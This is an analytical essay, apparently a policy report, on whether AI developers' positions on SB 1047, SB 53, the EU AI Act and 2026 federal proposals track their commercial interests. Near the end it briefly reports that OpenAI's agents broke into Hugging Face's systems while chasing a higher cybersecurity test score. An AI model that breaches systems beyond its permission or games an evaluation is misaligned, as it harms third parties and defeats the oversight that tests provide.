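Amodei exaggerated when he said that the law completely exempts companies below the revenue threshold. A smaller frontier developer must still publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and respect whistleblower protections. These duties are light, and they don't apply to a company that trains only smaller models.

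Amodei's description fits SB 53 better than Sacks's. The law mostly requires disclosure, and staff of the California State Assembly called it "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. OpenAI and Google can comply as easily as Anthropic. The maximum fine equals about eight minutes of revenue for a company with $65 billion in annual revenue and more than 17 hours for one with $501 million, but it would bankrupt neither.

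The law gives established developers a small advantage. According to its findings, the major ones had already adopted safety plans voluntarily, so it mainly required them to continue something they had already paid for. A challenger whose annual revenue passes $500 million has to start from scratch, though it gets some time to prepare. The threshold applies to the previous year's revenue, so a company that crosses it in March has until January before the full duties begin. Startups that adapt someone else's open-weight model appear to fall outside the law, because the definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing that the company itself has used or intends to use.

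SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, was much more demanding and had no revenue test. Its final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further) with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million. A startup with no sales that spent $150 million training a covered model would have had the same duties as Google, including a yearly outside audit and the ability to shut the model down.

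In a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the $100 million threshold would soon cover many startups. The firm had investments in nearly 100 AI developers and said that several had raised well over that sum to pay for training. Some startups could therefore have reached the threshold, but it applied to the cost of a single model, and a company that has raised $150 million may spread it over several. The firm also said that the law would cover anyone who modified a covered model in any way. But it wrote the letter before the last amendments, and under the final text, people who fine-tuned a model became "developers" only if they exceeded the limits on both computing and cost.

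The letter was more persuasive about open models. Even the final version of the bill required the original developer to test whether modified copies of its model posed an unreasonable risk, and to take reasonable care to prevent them from causing catastrophic harm. An open-weight developer would therefore have been accountable for changes made by strangers. The bill's supporters replied in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that developers could still publish a covered model after testing it and making a reasonable judgement about its risks. The final text also required a shutdown capability only for copies the developer controlled. Publishing a model would therefore have stayed legal, but it would have carried more legal risk than selling access to a closed one.

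Amodei said that Anthropic had objected to SB 1047's threshold because it was lower than SB 53's. The company's letters from the time support him only in part. In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) proposed keeping the $100 million threshold and letting a state agency raise it later. It asked for a higher threshold for fine-tuning, the greater of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, and repeated the worry that a new regulator might harm startups. A month later Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill would affect large developers "while largely exempting smaller players". That letter (Anthropic, 2024) lists several remaining concerns, but not the thresholds. Anthropic may have objected elsewhere, but in these letters it treated $100 million as a reasonable starting point.

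### Anthropic's proposal of June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic asked for much stricter rules than SB 53. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test each powerful model for its usefulness in cyberattacks and biological weapons, the risk of humans losing control of it, and its ability to speed up these dangers by automating research. The government could then block or reverse a release.

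The comparison with aviation can support either side of the argument. The Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency in Stigler's example, decided which airlines could exist, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration checks whether aircraft are safe. Anthropic wants an agency like the second. To keep it from controlling which companies can enter the market, Anthropic suggests several optional limits, such as making the agency go to court before it can punish anyone and forbidding it to favour a developer for reasons unrelated to its models' capabilities and test results.

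Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to publish a risk report every six months, engage an independent evaluator, run a security programme that could withstand attacks from outsiders and disloyal staff, and hire people to try to break into their systems. Fines would rise with a developer's global revenue.

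Most startups would have no duties under this plan, which supports Amodei's claim. The leading companies would also lose the most from any delay. Nothing in the framework would give Anthropic the power Baker feared, to decide who may use a competitor's model. The government would hold the power to block releases, and people who distrust the government have reason to worry whatever they think of Anthropic.

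The plan is much less favorable to companies that are about to become serious competitors. Its computing threshold is a tenth of SB 53's, so a company can be well behind the frontier and still exceed it. Once that company passed $500 million, it would face the same list of duties as one a hundred times larger, although Anthropic would scale the security measures to the damage that a stolen model could do. The spending test would cover a well-funded newcomer before it had sold anything. A developer would also have to publish a full report on any new model that was materially more capable than its own previous models in one of the risk areas, even if competitors had released better models long before. Amodei mentioned lighter tests for companies behind the frontier in August, but those belong to the process he recommended to the government, and the framework has no such tier. A weaker model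 should pass more easily, but its developer would still have to pay for the evaluation.

Anthropic admits that there isn't yet a mature group of independent evaluators, but its proposal would require developers to engage an evaluator within six months of the law's passage. Companies that already work with evaluators would have a head start, and the others might have to wait for one to become available.

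The rule has no exemption for open-weight developers. The agency could act against a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards active. A closed developer can keep those safeguards in place, but users of an open-weight model can remove them, so an equally capable open model would be more likely to fail this test. In extreme cases the agency could also order a developer to restrict access to a model already in use, which nobody can do once the parameters are public. These terms would hurt some of Anthropic's cheaper competitors, but they also reflect a real difference in risk, because a dangerous model is worse if its developer can't recall it. The disadvantage would be justified if future open models could help someone make a biological weapon. Otherwise, the rule would mostly protect closed developers from competition.

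Some less noticed terms of the framework would help the leading companies commercially. One would set up channels for large developers to tell each other and the government about "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a cheaper model on a better one's outputs without permission. Distillation can spread dangerous abilities to models without safeguards, but it is also a cheap way to catch up with Anthropic. Another term would create exceptions to antitrust law so that companies can share intelligence about biological threats. Both terms have a sensible safety purpose and also give large competitors more reasons to cooperate.

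Exempting small competitors from a safety rule can also exempt dangerous models. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called the 10²⁶ threshold an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might escape it. California's legislators acknowledged in the law itself that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. A lower threshold covers more of the dangerous models, but also more of the challengers. Concern about either safety or competition could therefore explain Anthropic's move from supporting 10²⁶ to proposing 10²⁵.

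### Profiting from weak rules

A developer can also profit by keeping rules weak. Suppose that $10 million of testing would prevent an accident that has a 1% chance of happening each year and would do $5 billion of damage to other people. If the developer doesn't have to test or pay for the damage, it saves $10 million, while the public bears an expected loss of $50 million a year. The developer can gain without hurting its competitors, so every developer can support the same position.

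The bootleggers and Baptists theory also applies to opponents of regulation. People who sincerely believe in free markets, or who fear that regulation will help China, supply the moral argument, and companies that would rather not pay for tests or damages benefit from it. R Street applies the theory only to those who want more regulation. It proposes private governance, in which competing organisations set and enforce standards, and offers credit-rating agencies as a model. That is an unfortunate choice, because before the 2008 financial crisis the agencies gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities whose issuers had chosen and paid them. In its framework, Anthropic recognises that AI developers might likewise look for the most generous evaluator, and suggests assigning evaluators at random in high-stakes cases.

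An industry can also regulate itself under government supervision. Amodei has supported an idea from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, for an organisation like FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under a federal agency's oversight. Such a body would have expert staff, but its largest members could try to write standards that match what they already do.

A weak law can be more useful to a company than no law if it prevents a stricter one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI bills through June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state proposals failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This may be because modest laws were easier to pass, or wiser. But a company that already meets a standard gains a lot when the state adopts it, because the company can say it is regulated without having had to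 change anything.

Federal pre-emption of state laws can produce the same benefit faster. OpenAI published a proposal for a national regime in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critical reading of that proposal by the Institute for Security and Technology, found that it specified pre-emption far more fully than the thresholds, the methods of measurement or the organisations that would assess models. If Congress enacted pre-emption first and worked out the rest later, developers would escape state laws years before the federal duties meant to replace them took effect.

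Anthropic took a less convenient position the same month. *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the company asked Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, while President Trump was urging Congress to override them. Under Anthropic's framework, the federal law would override state laws only on the subjects it covered, and complying with it would not protect a developer from lawsuits. A broader override of state laws and protection from lawsuits would be worth a lot to a large developer, so giving them up counts against the idea that Anthropic's proposals are only a plan for profit.

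Anthropic has also asked for weaker rules. In its July 2024 letter on SB 1047, it asked California to drop the proposed regulator, let companies decide what their safety plans contained, limit most penalties to cases where a catastrophe had already happened, and allow 15 days instead of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Its stated reason was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, which was plausible in 2024, but every one of these changes would also have made the law cheaper for Anthropic. The letter is evidence against the view that the company always wants the strictest possible rules.

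### Is AI concentrated because of regulation or because of computing costs?

Only a handful of companies trained frontier models before SB 53 became law, so existing regulation can't explain why there are so few. Amodei attributes this to the technology, because more computing produces better models and power therefore tends to go to whoever has the most computing. He thinks open-weight models only partly counter this, because people still need chips to run them.

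The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued that AI has features of a natural monopoly, an industry that one company can supply more cheaply than two. Training a model costs much more than answering a question with it, and the largest company can spread that training cost over the most customers. More users may also bring more data and better models.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that the AI market can support several companies if it is large enough relative to the cost of training. Their example is a model that costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run, and brings in more than $10 billion. They also doubt that user data matters as much as it once did, because developers now improve models largely by setting them problems whose answers a computer can check.

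Goldstein and Salib's main argument is about companies that can save a great deal of money by staying slightly behind the leaders. GPT-4, the best model of 2023, cost OpenAI over $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a better model, V3, that had cost just over $5 million to train. Critics object that this figure leaves out the research behind the model, and Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure does too. They cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years and less than $100 million about three months after that.

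Goldstein and Salib use the same scaling laws as Amodei but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Because each further improvement at the frontier takes a huge increase in computing, Amodei infers that only the richest can lead, while Goldstein and Salib infer that nearly everyone else can come close. Both inferences can be true, but they matter to different people. A customer who wants a cheap assistant is well served by a model six months behind the best, while a government worried about cyberattacks may care mainly about who has the best one.

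The essay has limits. Both authors have roles at the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm co-sponsored SB 1047, and a finding that competition is healthy makes safety rules look less risky. Their cost figures for leading models are small compared with Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments, though much of that is for serving customers as well as training. They also accept that chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated than models, which partly supports Amodei.

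If they are right about the followers, a safety rule's effect on competition depends mostly on whether it slows those companies down. They put the gap between the leaders and the best open models at about six months. A rule that delayed only the leaders would narrow that gap, while one that delayed every follower by another six months would double the time in which the leaders could charge high prices for abilities nobody else offered. SB 53 does little to narrow or widen the gap. Anthropic's June proposal could do either, depending on how long the tests take, how many evaluators there are, and how the agency treats open-weight models.

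Kahn defends regulation by pointing out that San Francisco has food-safety rules and more than 3,000 restaurants. But restaurants are cheap to open, so the example shows only that safety rules needn't destroy competition in an industry that is easy to enter. Aircraft manufacturing is closer to frontier AI. Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners under strict safety certification, but designing an airliner costs billions, so there would probably be few manufacturers even without certification.

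## Have companies' positions on regulation followed their commercial interests?

Critics can attribute any position a company takes on regulation to self-interest. If it opposes a rule, they can say it wants to avoid the cost, and if it supports the rule, they can say it wants to burden its rivals. Anyone testing this explanation therefore has to predict a company's position from its commercial interests before looking at the position it took.

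A developer that follows its commercial interest would likely oppose rules that would soon cost it money or delay its products, and tolerate rules that are far off, match what it already does, or mainly hurt others. Its position would also likely change when its business does, even if the evidence of danger stays the same.

### OpenAI

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, suggested "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain level of capability. In the hearing he went further, proposing an agency that could take a licence away.

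OpenAI had released GPT-4 two months earlier, after more than six months of testing, and nobody had a better model. A licence would have added little to what the company already spent and made it harder for competitors to catch up, so the licensing proposal fits the prediction. But Altman did not invent the view to protect the company, because he had called for government regulation of advanced AI on his blog in early 2015, months before OpenAI existed.

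OpenAI behaved differently in Europe, where a binding law was close. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on documents that TIME obtained from the European Commission. In September 2022, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a "high-risk" system, a label that would have imposed strict duties of transparency, traceability and human oversight. It also asked them to scrap an amendment that would have applied the label to systems whose output people could mistake for human work. The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment, and it gave general-purpose models a shorter list of duties. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied to reduce the burden on large providers, so the outcome can't be attributed to OpenAI alone.

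The dates make this seem less hypocritical. OpenAI wrote its paper before it released ChatGPT or GPT-4, and it is consistent to think that GPT-3 was harmless and that its successors might not be. But in May 2023, shortly after the Senate hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the act. He soon withdrew the warning. He had supported a hypothetical American licence but threatened to leave Europe over an actual law, as one would expect if commercial interests shaped his position.

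California's SB 1047 was another bill that might have become law. On 21 August 2024 OpenAI (2024) told the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that it opposed the bill because the federal government should regulate frontier models. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, that state agencies would compete with federal ones for scarce experts, and that engineers and companies might leave California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, complained that Altman had called for regulation but stopped supporting it once lawmakers proposed some.

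Someone could hold Kwon's view and oppose SB 1047 without a financial motive. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had objected to the bill two weeks earlier in a letter that Kwon quoted (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She represents part of Silicon Valley, so she isn't perfectly neutral, but she doesn't run an AI company. A stronger reason to doubt OpenAI's stated principle is that the company later dropped it.

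In March 2025 OpenAI asked the new Trump administration to shield developers from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. Two months later Altman testified in the Senate again and, according to Fortune (2025), said he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". When Senator Ted Cruz asked about a European-style system of prior approval, Altman said it would be disastrous, although he had proposed something very like prior approval in 2023.

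Commercial interest explains this reversal well. OpenAI had far more competition than in 2023 and was raising enormous sums for data centres, so delay would have hurt it more. It was also changing its structure. In 2023 Altman had assured senators that "binding legal commitments" capped investors' profits, but OpenAI removed the caps when it reorganised in October 2025. Two other changes may also have contributed. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 made Chinese competition look much more serious, and the new government was hostile to safety regulation, so an advocate who wanted any influence had a reason to change his tone. Neither change was evidence that frontier models had become safer.

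OpenAI then moved partway back. In August 2025 it asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. In its blueprint of 2 June 2026, OpenAI called the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois a foundation for federal legislation. It proposed yearly outside audits for large developers and compulsory pre-release evaluation of the most capable models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing body. It also opposed "blanket safe harbors" from liability.

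A company that only wanted to avoid costs would not have volunteered for these duties. But the terms protect OpenAI from delays to model releases, which would hurt it most. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed its deadline for any reason, including a shortage of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks once the federal framework was in place.

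In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, urged states to pass laws that mirror one another until they amount to a national standard, an approach he calls "reverse federalism". In 2024 the company had told Wiener that states should leave frontier safety to Washington. OpenAI may have changed its position because Congress kept failing to act, but California's new law also required much less of the company than SB 1047 would have. Even so, Lehane warned states against "policy creep".

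### Anthropic

Anthropic first responded to SB 1047 as companies usually do. In a July 2024 letter, it refused to support the bill as it stood and asked for changes that would have made compliance cheaper. The legislature made many of them. On 21 August, the day OpenAI declared its opposition, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain.

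Commercial interest does not easily explain the difference between those two letters. Both companies sold access to closed models, were based in San Francisco, and would have faced the same audits and liability. Anthropic was smaller and poorer, so a fixed cost would have hurt it more. The remaining commercial explanation is that Anthropic sells partly on a reputation for caution, which fighting a safety bill would have damaged. Its endorsement was also too guarded to do the company much harm. According to The Nation (2024), Anthropic, like OpenAI and Google, still belonged to TechNet, a trade group that lobbied against the bill.

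In June 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Amodei opposed it in *The New York Times* and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* presented this as an established company's attempt to shut out rivals. But the article's own expert, Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, thought a national transparency rule was "absolutely the way to go" and that 50 separate state laws would be burdensome. Those laws would have burdened Anthropic too, which somewhat weakens the charge. OpenAI and Google both wanted relief from state laws, and Google asked the administration for pre-emption in March 2025.

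Anthropic's stand also lost it goodwill in Washington. eWeek's *Anthropic Feud With the White House Exposes Deep Divide on AI Oversight* (2025) connects Sacks's attack that October with the company's support for state regulation, at a time when federal contractors were among its customers. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* read Amodei's conciliatory reply as an attempt to calm investors. If investors needed calming, the policy work was a commercial risk. The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1, so many others opposed it too, but Anthropic's position on this question ran against its short-term interest.

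Anthropic's support for SB 53 in September 2025 is much weaker evidence of its motives. The law mainly required things Anthropic already did, so a company in its position would have endorsed it whether it was sincere or cynical. The same is true of its support for New York's RAISE Act. In June 2025, Anthropic's Jack Clark complained that the bill was broad enough to endanger smaller companies. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version closer to SB 53 in December, both Anthropic and OpenAI supported it.

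Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed it not to train or release models with certain dangerous capabilities until it had adequate safeguards, even if that meant stopping while others went on. In February 2026, the company removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it was leading the race and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant, and it added regular public risk reports. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping while competitors carried on would help nobody.

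This is the clearest case of Anthropic following its commercial interest. The promise required little of the company while its models were weak, and Anthropic withdrew it as they approached the point where keeping it might have meant a large commercial sacrifice. Anthropic can't say the danger had receded, because Amodei wrote four months later that the risks were "clearly here". Kaplan's argument is still serious. If a cautious developer stops and a reckless one takes its place, the public gains nothing, and only a rule that binds both can solve that problem. Anthropic asked for such a rule in June. But if the company will restrain itself only when its rivals must do the same, outsiders have good reason to want the law instead of relying on its voluntary promises.

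The June proposal would let the government block the release of a model, including one of Anthropic's own. Anthropic made it only months before selling shares to the public. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted that the proposal went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would call it an attempt to lock in Anthropic's dominance. Whatever its effect on smaller rivals, short-term profit does not easily explain why a company would request a government veto over new models.

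Amodei attributes the change to new evidence. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 the risks were foreseeable but their exact form was not, so detailed rules might have produced useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He therefore favoured disclosure first. Anthropic gave California much the same argument in 2024, so he did not make up this reasoning afterwards. He says he changed his mind because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model so good at finding weaknesses in software that it "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". But his account is too simple, because in July 2023 he had told a Senate subcommittee that new models should have to pass safety tests before release, as cars and aeroplanes do. He thus went from compulsory testing to disclosure and back. Disclosure was also the cheapest position for Anthropic, although it was probably the only one with a chance of becoming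 law.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

The older technology companies' positions have followed their commercial interests more predictably. On the EU AI Act, Google and Microsoft argued that the strictest duties should fall on businesses that use AI for high-risk purposes, rather than on the often larger companies that build general-purpose models. Perrigo found that OpenAI made a similar argument. This position is defensible, because a hospital, for example, knows more than a model's developer about how it uses the model, but it would also have moved the cost of compliance from the sellers to their customers.

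Google, Meta and Microsoft all declined to support SB 1047. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that a legislative analysis listed Google as opposed unless the bill was amended and Meta as having "concerns". Google said the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, in a letter quoted by Local News Matters. Meta made nearly the same complaint, according to the Reuters report in XM's *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs*. A Microsoft lobbyist told The Nation that the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law. All three companies sent lawmakers long letters, but The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) found that they said little about the bill's whistleblower protections.

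In 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for licences for the most capable AI models and for the data centres that run them. Like OpenAI's Sam Altman, he was proposing a system that did not exist. Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer and one of the few companies that could easily have qualified for a licence.

Meta's concerns about SB 1047 followed from its commercial position. It was then the leading American publisher of open-weight models and had the most to lose from liability for what other people did with them. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use voluntarily to show compliance with the AI Act. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral all signed. Commercial interest can explain Meta's refusal, but it can't easily explain why Mistral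 signed, since Mistral also published open models.

The companies' behaviour over open models in July 2026 also fits poorly with the theory that their positions follow their commercial interests. Jensen Huang of Nvidia organised the letter supporting open weights, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta joined him. Nvidia's motive is obvious. But Google and OpenAI earn their money from closed models, and limits on open ones would remove cheap competition. Meta signed three months after releasing its own best model as a closed one. This is only modest evidence against self-interest, because all of them also publish some open models or host them for customers, and signing a letter commits them to little. Anthropic, whose business is almost entirely closed, was the leading developer that asked for tighter controls on how China obtains the means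 to build open models.

### Elon Musk

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks. The letter called on all developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada that month, and he announced it in July. A pause would have suited a latecomer like him, because it would have held back OpenAI while he hired staff and bought chips.

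Yet Musk had warned about advanced AI since at least 2014 and had helped found OpenAI partly for that reason. Researchers with no competing company signed the same letter, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Musk's commercial stake therefore explains the timing and the specific remedy better than it explains his fear of AI. But he started xAI four months after calling for a pause, which shows that he was unwilling to stop on his own. Anthropic reached the same position in 2026.

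SB 1047 was a better test, because by August 2024 Musk had a commercial reason to oppose it. xAI had just raised $6 billion and was building one of the world's largest computing clusters, so its next models would almost certainly have come under the bill. Musk called it "a tough call" and said that California should probably pass it. He was suing OpenAI, which opposed the bill, and may have enjoyed disagreeing with it. But the bill would have imposed the same duties on both companies, and xAI would have had more work to do because its safety staff was much smaller. His support therefore counts against the view that his position followed his commercial interests.

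### Mistral and Cédric O

Cédric O's position on EU technology regulation changed after he left the French government. As secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022, he helped to conclude two strict EU laws on large online platforms during France's presidency of the EU Council. In 2023 he became a co-founding adviser to Mistral, a new French developer of open-weight models, and a shareholder in it. That October he warned that the AI Act could kill the company.

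A month later, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct, initially without penalties, instead of binding rules. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology. The proposal would have suited Mistral because it had a small staff and the Parliament's text would have placed duties on models it was giving away.

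O's position closely matches his financial interest, and it looks worse beside his support for earlier laws when he was in office. It isn't quite a reversal, though, because those laws restrained large American companies, while the AI Act threatened a French competitor. A minister who wanted Europe to have its own technology industry could have supported the earlier laws and opposed the AI Act even if he owned no shares. The governments also had their own reasons, since President Macron wanted a national champion and Germany had a developer, Aleph Alpha, to protect.

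The three governments lost most of the argument. The December 2023 deal kept binding duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful, but exempted open models from some of the paperwork. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and a new flagship model whose parameters it kept private. This annoyed members of the European Parliament who had heard Mistral described as Europe's independent, open alternative to American technology. Mistral was entitled to change its business, but the episode is a good reason to ask about a startup's commercial plans before accepting its claims about the harm a law would do.

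### How often the prediction held

The table lists the main changes in position in chronological order. A case is evidence against the self-interest explanation if the company took a position that would probably cost it money and that similar companies avoided.

| Date | Position | What interest predicts | Result | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | OpenAI, Google and Microsoft seek lighter duties under the EU AI Act | The same | Fits | Users of a model may control its risks better |
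| March 2023 | Musk calls for a pause | The same, for a latecomer | Fits | He had warned of the danger for years |
| May 2023 | Altman calls for licensing | The same, for the leader | Fits | He had wanted regulation since 2015 |
| Late 2023 | Mistral and O resist binding rules on models | The same | Fits | Concern for European industry |
| August 2024 | OpenAI, Google and Meta object to SB 1047 | The same | Fits | Belief in federal regulation |
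| August 2024 | Anthropic cautiously favours the amended SB 1047 | Opposition or silence | **Against, weakly** | Concern about safety; its reputation |
| August 2024 | Musk supports SB 1047 | Opposition | **Against** | Long-held fear of AI; his feud with OpenAI |
| March–May 2025 | OpenAI seeks pre-emption and rejects prior approval | The same | Fits | New government; Chinese competition |
| June 2025 | Anthropic opposes the moratorium on state laws | Support | **Against** | Belief that some rules are better than none |
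| July 2025 | Meta refuses the EU code and Mistral signs it | Refusal by both | Mixed | Different views of the legal risk |
| September–December 2025 | Anthropic supports SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | Support, since both match its practice | No real test | Concern about safety |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its unilateral pause | The same | Fits | Pausing alone may achieve nothing |
| June 2026 | OpenAI proposes compulsory tests without a veto, plus pre-emption | Pre-emption without the tests | Mixed | New evidence of danger |
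| June 2026 | Anthropic asks for a government power to block releases | Opposition | **Against** | New evidence of danger |
| July 2026 | Google and OpenAI sign the open-weights letter | Silence | **Against, weakly** | They publish some open models too |

Seven rows are "fits" and five are cases against the self-interest explanation, but comparing the totals would be misleading. In nearly every "fit", a sincere belief would have led to the same position, so those rows can't be used to distinguish the two explanations. The cases against are more informative because they have fewer possible causes. Three of the five are Anthropic's, which suggests that self-interest explains some developers' positions much better than others'.

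The timing of companies' positions suggests that they followed commercial interests. OpenAI and Microsoft called for AI licensing when no legislature was close to requiring it. Anthropic promised to pause when it had no model worth pausing. When a binding law was close to passing or a promise was about to become expensive, most of them argued for a later, lighter or national alternative.

### The plans of Altman, Amodei and Hassabis

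By the middle of July 2026, the heads of the three leading closed developers had each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Amodei published his in June, and Altman followed on 1 July with an article in the *Financial Times*, which SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) summarises. Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, assess capabilities and risks, and give the technology to countries and companies that followed the rules. He was unusually frank, for someone under commercial pressure himself, in saying that the forum would also "guard against the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing".

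Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, gives more detail about the FINRA-style body that Amodei has since supported. Companies would pay for most of it, the federal government would oversee it, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. At first, developers would voluntarily submit frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could sell it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

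Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) found that Amodei, Hassabis and Altman all wanted outside testing before release, American leadership, and rules only for the most powerful models. They differed over who should have final authority. Amodei would let a federal agency block releases from the start, Hassabis would begin with an industry-funded body and voluntary reviews, and Altman would use access to models and markets to make countries and companies comply. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, adds that all three would let a single body restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. That overstates the agreement, because OpenAI's blueprint, published a month before Altman's article, explicitly denied CAISI the power to block anything.

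Each plan partly reflects its sponsor's interests. OpenAI's domestic plan would leave OpenAI to decide whether to release a model, while Altman's international forum has no obvious means of checking what happens inside a data centre. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would help write the first tests they had to pass. He recognises the problem and wants the body to develop its own secret tests later, but he gives no date. His plan treats smaller competitors better than Anthropic's does in one respect, because it identifies frontier models by regularly updated scores on capability tests rather than by a fixed amount of computing. A company that stayed a generation behind could therefore remain exempt however much it spent. An open-weight model that reached the frontier would face the same tests as a closed one, whatever country it came from.

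Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised Hassabis's proposal, and Jack Clark called it "excellent". *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis' FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (Kahn, 2026) reported the growing support within a week. A critic could see this agreement among rivals as a cartel forming, and Axios notes that startups and open-source developers would find certification much harder than the three leaders would. But rivals would also agree if they had all seen the same alarming test results, and all three pointed to the same dangers in cyberattacks and biological weapons.

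A third explanation is that the companies wanted predictable rules, which assumes neither a cartel nor a change of mind. The federal government had begun to regulate without a plan. That summer it had restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then limited the first release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to partners it approved. Once officials are holding up products, a developer gains from a process with known tests and deadlines, even a demanding one. Lehane came close to saying this in July, when he asked for "a consistent and repeatable approach". This explanation fits OpenAI's and Google's July statements well, but it is less convincing for Amodei, who asked for a stronger government veto than officials had written into any rule.

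The August agreement was weaker than what any of the companies had proposed for the long run. On 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House and agreed to a framework under which the government may review frontier models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the framework is voluntary and that the administration does not plan to publish it. Smaller developers were understandably unhappy, because the companies at the meeting knew which models the rules covered and their competitors did not.

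## Was the September 2026 call to slow AI development self-serving?

Five weeks after that White House meeting, the heads of four competing developers publicly agreed that AI development should slow down. Slowing down normally costs a company money, but it can be profitable if competitors have to slow down too. Anthropic, whose chief executive started the discussion, was also about to sell shares to the public.

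### From Coxon's resignation to Amodei's essay

AI companies and researchers had been discussing a slowdown all summer. In June Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should make such decisions, not companies acting alone. In July a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That month, OpenAI researchers were among those who signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories wrote that the world lacked the "technical and governance tools" to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole,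 and Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

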